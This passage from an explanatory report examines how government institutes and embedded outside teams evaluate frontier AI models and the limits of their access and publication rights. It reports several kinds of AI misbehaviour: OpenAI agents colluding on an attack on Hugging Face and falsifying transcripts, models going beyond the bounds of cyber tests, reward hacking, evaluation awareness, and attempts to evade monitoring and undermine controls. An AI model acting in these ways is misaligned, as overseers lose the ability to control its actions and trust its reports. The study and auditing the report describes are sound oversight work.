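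None of this makes the 94% wrong. The outside team with its 50 requests could confirm it and still reject Lutnick's conclusion.

### When a government directs its evaluator

Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI will also "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network of government institutes. An evaluator with these instructions can still measure accurately, but readers should ask which models and questions it was told not to study.

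In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models internally. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

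Withholding results can mislead the public even if every published number is right. If an institute tests ten domestic models and ten foreign ones, finds serious faults in five of each, and publishes only the foreign results, readers will know of five faulty foreign models and no faulty domestic ones. An outsider can't correct this impression by repeating the published tests, because the evidence of domestic faults is in the unpublished ones.

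Leadership changes have added to the doubts about CAISI. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been standing in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

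CAISI has lacked influence. According to Transformer, it appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted access to Mythos and Fable in 2026, but its evaluation seems to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer also notes that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, since CAISI may have reported its findings privately or in classified form.

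AISI is also close to political power. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that it was moving to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. These connections may help its warnings get heard, but a future prime minister could use them to suppress a report. The British government also has ties to the developers whose models it tests. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million of credits to a new government laboratory, separate from AISI, that will use AI to detect biological threats.

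### Software, money and private test data

Small evaluators can use an institute's software without having its access. AISI gives away Inspect, a program for running evaluations. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a solver that prompts the model and lets it use tools, and a scorer that marks the result. The two researchers with 100 papers would put the papers in the dataset, use their harness as the solver, and write a scorer that passes an attempt only if every figure matches. They would still have to judge for themselves whether that scoring rule is any good. Inspect can send the same test to many companies' models and to open-weight ones, and it saves a log of each attempt. Using it saves the researchers weeks of programming and makes it easier for someone else to rerun their work.

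AISI also offers more than £15 million in grants for outside research on making AI safer. The network's guidance on running and reporting tests is free to everyone.

The American government has concentrated on test data and partnerships. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In March CAISI joined the non-profit OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating AI while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Such methods could eventually help in the common case where a tester won't show a developer its questions and the developer won't show the tester its model.

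An institute's partners can also publish when the institute does not. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI in chemistry, in October 2026 through a partnership with the renamed CAISSI.

### When two laboratories run the same test

The institutes have also tested models together. Their 2025 exercise on agents mainly compared methods. Automated marking was less reliable in Telugu, so if two laboratories ran the same tasks on the same model, one in English and one in Telugu, their results could differ partly because of the automated judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now advises evaluators to consider several languages and cultures, since safeguards may also work differently across them.

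Different settings can lead laboratories to different results even when they test in the same language. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 consistently solved five of AISI's six longest cyber tasks. It solved the sixth consistently only when AISI removed the limit. A laboratory that kept the limit and one that removed it would disagree about the sixth task, even if both ran it correctly.

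Two laboratories that used identical software, settings and marking could still get different results by chance. If each made ten attempts with a model whose true success rate was 30%, their results would differ by three or more successes about 22% of the time. For example, one might report 2 in 10 and the other 5 in 10. They should pool their logs and run more attempts before looking for a fault in each other's work.

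## What changes when a developer invites a small team inside?

Outside testers and government institutes have mostly tested unreleased models in the last days or weeks before launch. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to allow embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company with access to its internal models, records and staff.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model isn't enough. First, a model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it, for instance by interfering with its successor's training. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs, and testers who receive only the model can't inspect those. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual,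 a problem known as evaluation awareness. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this work, but the first two reasons don't depend on who gives them.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented example began before those promises. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately on a security test, coordinated an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR. Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, and was on contract to METR.

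METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how a planned two-day visit to OpenAI at the end of July grew into three visits. The researchers sent OpenAI a first report with questions about how the company had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they noted that the records were incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set during a final two-day visit in the middle of the month.

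The extra visits improved the findings. The researchers had thought that a word in the agents' messages was the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent. A team that left after two days would have published that mistake and had less complete records to work from.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free API credits and estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 of them. That is ten times what HAL spent on its whole leaderboard and 400 times OpenAI's standard research award. Three people could do the work only because OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied the computing and unusually high rate limits.

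They needed so much computing because they had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to get through. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had less than seven minutes for each transcript, even if they had done nothing else. They therefore delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

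This matters more for some findings than for others. Anyone with access can read the messages and see that the agents communicated and worked together. The frequency of each kind of activity is less certain because a model sorted the messages, and it separated two kinds of cheating so poorly that the researchers merged them into one category. Some figures also come from small samples. In nine of 30 randomly chosen records (Wilson interval 17% to 48%), the agent had received tasks that originated with a single coordinating agent.

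The agents had also falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated, though all the falsification the researchers saw was on a small scale. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data.

OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could examine, and the agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned remedies. The researchers didn't see OpenAI's separate report on the incident before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. Their investigation is therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved over several days in July, but not about how well OpenAI handled the incident.

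OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general account of the scope and terms. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased others. They were able to state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

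The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR says they knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Evaluators seldom admit so plainly that wanting to be invited back can affect what they write, and the admission gives readers reason to trust the report's stated facts more than its tone.

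### The promises of September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too.

OpenAI followed this with four priority areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish. Reuters adds that OpenAI wanted both sides to agree on scope and access before testing. Assessors would disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings, while OpenAI could still protect sensitive information.

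Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not yet decided what Faculty would be able to see or how Faculty would report. Because Faculty belongs to a large consulting firm, the choice did little to show whether a small, independently funded team could do the same job.

More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have, at minimum, control over their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. At the end of the month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which listed independent evaluation among its four safety measures but didn't specify how to carry it out.

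### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe those two organisations' roles.

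| Assessor | Subject | Size of the job | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Six people for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; training data, test results and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports, with the right to explain how redactions affect the conclusions |
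| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | One training run, OpenAI's largest with reinforcement learning; a second assessment still under discussion | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff | Findings, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
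| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Interpretability researchers working inside OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Lessons as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR will examine reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for successful attempts. The model may learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR can follow one model through training and look for when a bad habit appeared. It sets its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

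Apollo's work is closer to checking a set of claims. OpenAI claims that training hasn't rewarded subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. No customer could test the third claim, and even with the records, it is difficult to prove that something never happened. If Apollo searched 10,000 randomly chosen internal sessions and found no attempt, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 300 attempts in a million sessions. This estimate also assumes that Apollo's search would recognise every attempt, which depends on the fourth claim.

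Goodfire's agreement resembles contract work, as thezvi points out. OpenAI's own researchers will use the findings to improve its models, so this is strictly second-party evaluation, regardless of the quality of the science. *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers all its outside assessors payment or API credits, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. METR accepts only the credits, but its account of the Hugging Face investigation suggests that an unpaid evaluator can also feel pressure to stay welcome.

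### Whom can the assessors talk to?

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seemed able to speak with OpenAI employees. OpenAI's descriptions support this, since they list conversations with its researchers among the resources for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR or Goodfire.

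OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The company would therefore know if an employee raised a concern about a manager's decision. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

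None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. Documents show what a company decided, but messages can show which warnings its staff raised before the decision. Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

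These restrictions make it hard to describe the pilots as offering the promised employee-like access. METR said in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI gives assessors some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems where the work calls for them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. If an assessor finds something odd, the documents needed to investigate it may be out of scope, whereas an employee could usually follow it up.

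### The dispute over publication

Developers had much tighter control over publication before the pilots. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, testers had to get written approval before publishing their work. The contracts also treated a model's output as confidential until OpenAI released the model. This clause would matter most for models that OpenAI keeps for its own staff and never releases, which are the cases for which Apollo wants embedded evaluation. One excerpt exempts academic and other noncommercial publications based on the publicly available version.

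In October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The two people said that both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. Another source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. So even by the companies' own accounts, new evaluators working with Anthropic lacked the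 freedom Amodei had described, and OpenAI still decided which facts were confidential.

Evaluators have not always had the right to mention a redaction. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers of such a summary can't tell whether an omission is a minor technical detail or the most worrying finding.

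Apollo negotiated better terms for its pilot. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit what readers can judge. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights.

The rules are stricter for information from conversations. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company keep a true statement out of the report when no document backs it up. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo may say that the company declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

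METR spent months at Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably explained most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow this down. METR disclosed that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore can't check METR's reasons for thinking that the acceleration could continue.

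Anthropic may have had a legitimate reason. Details of what limits a company's research would be very useful to a competitor, but they are also central to judging whether the research could run out of control. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that trade secrets and evidence of risk can overlap. A rule against hiding unfavourable findings can't settle such a case, because the same paragraph may be both unfavourable and commercially valuable.

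### Three dismissals

OpenAI added to doubts about the pilots by dismissing three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved in the METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators.

According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. The three researchers say they fear OpenAI is retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and said nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk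 back".

People who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly, and a company can have good reason to discipline staff who share confidential material. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared and what permission they had. Their criticism of the pilots is easier to assess, because the published terms confirm that the pilots give less access than employees have.

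Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious. An OpenAI researcher who meets an assessor now has to consider whether a helpful answer might count as sharing too much. Even the people on OpenAI's approved list, who have permission to talk, may still be unsure what they can say.

### Why the developers want control

Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed having employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, because they worried about leaks to rivals. During the review of OpenAI's monitoring system, staff accompanied the two researchers, who used company devices that never left the building.

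The tests themselves could also do harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum says few outside organisations can carry out assessments that are both rigorous and secure. A small non-profit may understand models very well but be unable to protect a copy of one from a determined thief.

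These are good reasons to vet assessors for security, supervise their equipment and keep dangerous tests on the developer's premises. They are weaker reasons for the developer to choose which employees an assessor may interview, since it can require the same confidentiality whoever is interviewed. They justify removing secrets from a report, but not editing its conclusions.

A ban on working at two companies at once would also burden small evaluators more than large ones. Accenture could assign a separate team to each company. METR is much smaller and would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI if the ban applied to whole organisations. The public would then lose an evaluator that can compare the two.

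OpenAI's protocols include procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. OpenAI argues that embedded assessment is new and has no agreed standards, and says it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That argument is reasonable for a first pilot, but it would be less persuasive if the second round had the same limits.

### How far the pilots go

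The pilots gave evaluators clearly more time. The Hugging Face investigators had six days on site, and the review of OpenAI's monitoring system lasted 16 business days, both less than AEF-1's minimum of 20 business days. Transluce's assessment lasted six weeks, or about 30 business days, and Apollo's lasted four months, or more than 80. Both exceed the minimum, though 30 days may still be short for a team that must first learn an unfamiliar company's systems.

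They do less well against the evaluators' letter. Apollo controls its conclusions but not all of the supporting evidence it can publish. Access is deep in places but narrow overall. Evaluators also have little protection if OpenAI retaliates by not inviting them back, which would be hard to prove.

In January 2026, researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. These run from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. OpenAI's pilots are much closer to AAL-1, because Apollo's and Transluce's run for fixed periods, METR's covers one training run, and all three depend on OpenAI to supply complete records. The Hugging Face investigators found gaps in the data, asked for a better set, and received it. A company that wanted to deceive them could have refused, or supplied data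 with gaps that were harder to notice.

The proposal also expects auditors to assess a developer's practices against relevant standards. thezvi notes that none of the four pilots examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. For example, Apollo might find that a model tried to evade monitoring, but not be asked to check whether managers followed the company's rules when they learned of it.

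Experts told Reuters that companies could dictate how outsiders examine them if there are no agreed standards and legislation for independent reviews. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence said evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An organisation that objects to the terms can refuse to sign, just as Goodfire refused to be bought, but it then has to test the released model like any other customer.

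Transluce's planned return in early 2027 could fill part of the gap. OpenAI intends to give it access to more models, deeper access to the alignment tests, and information on how the test results affect release decisions. Transluce could then examine whether a bad result had changed a release decision, which testing the model alone can't show.
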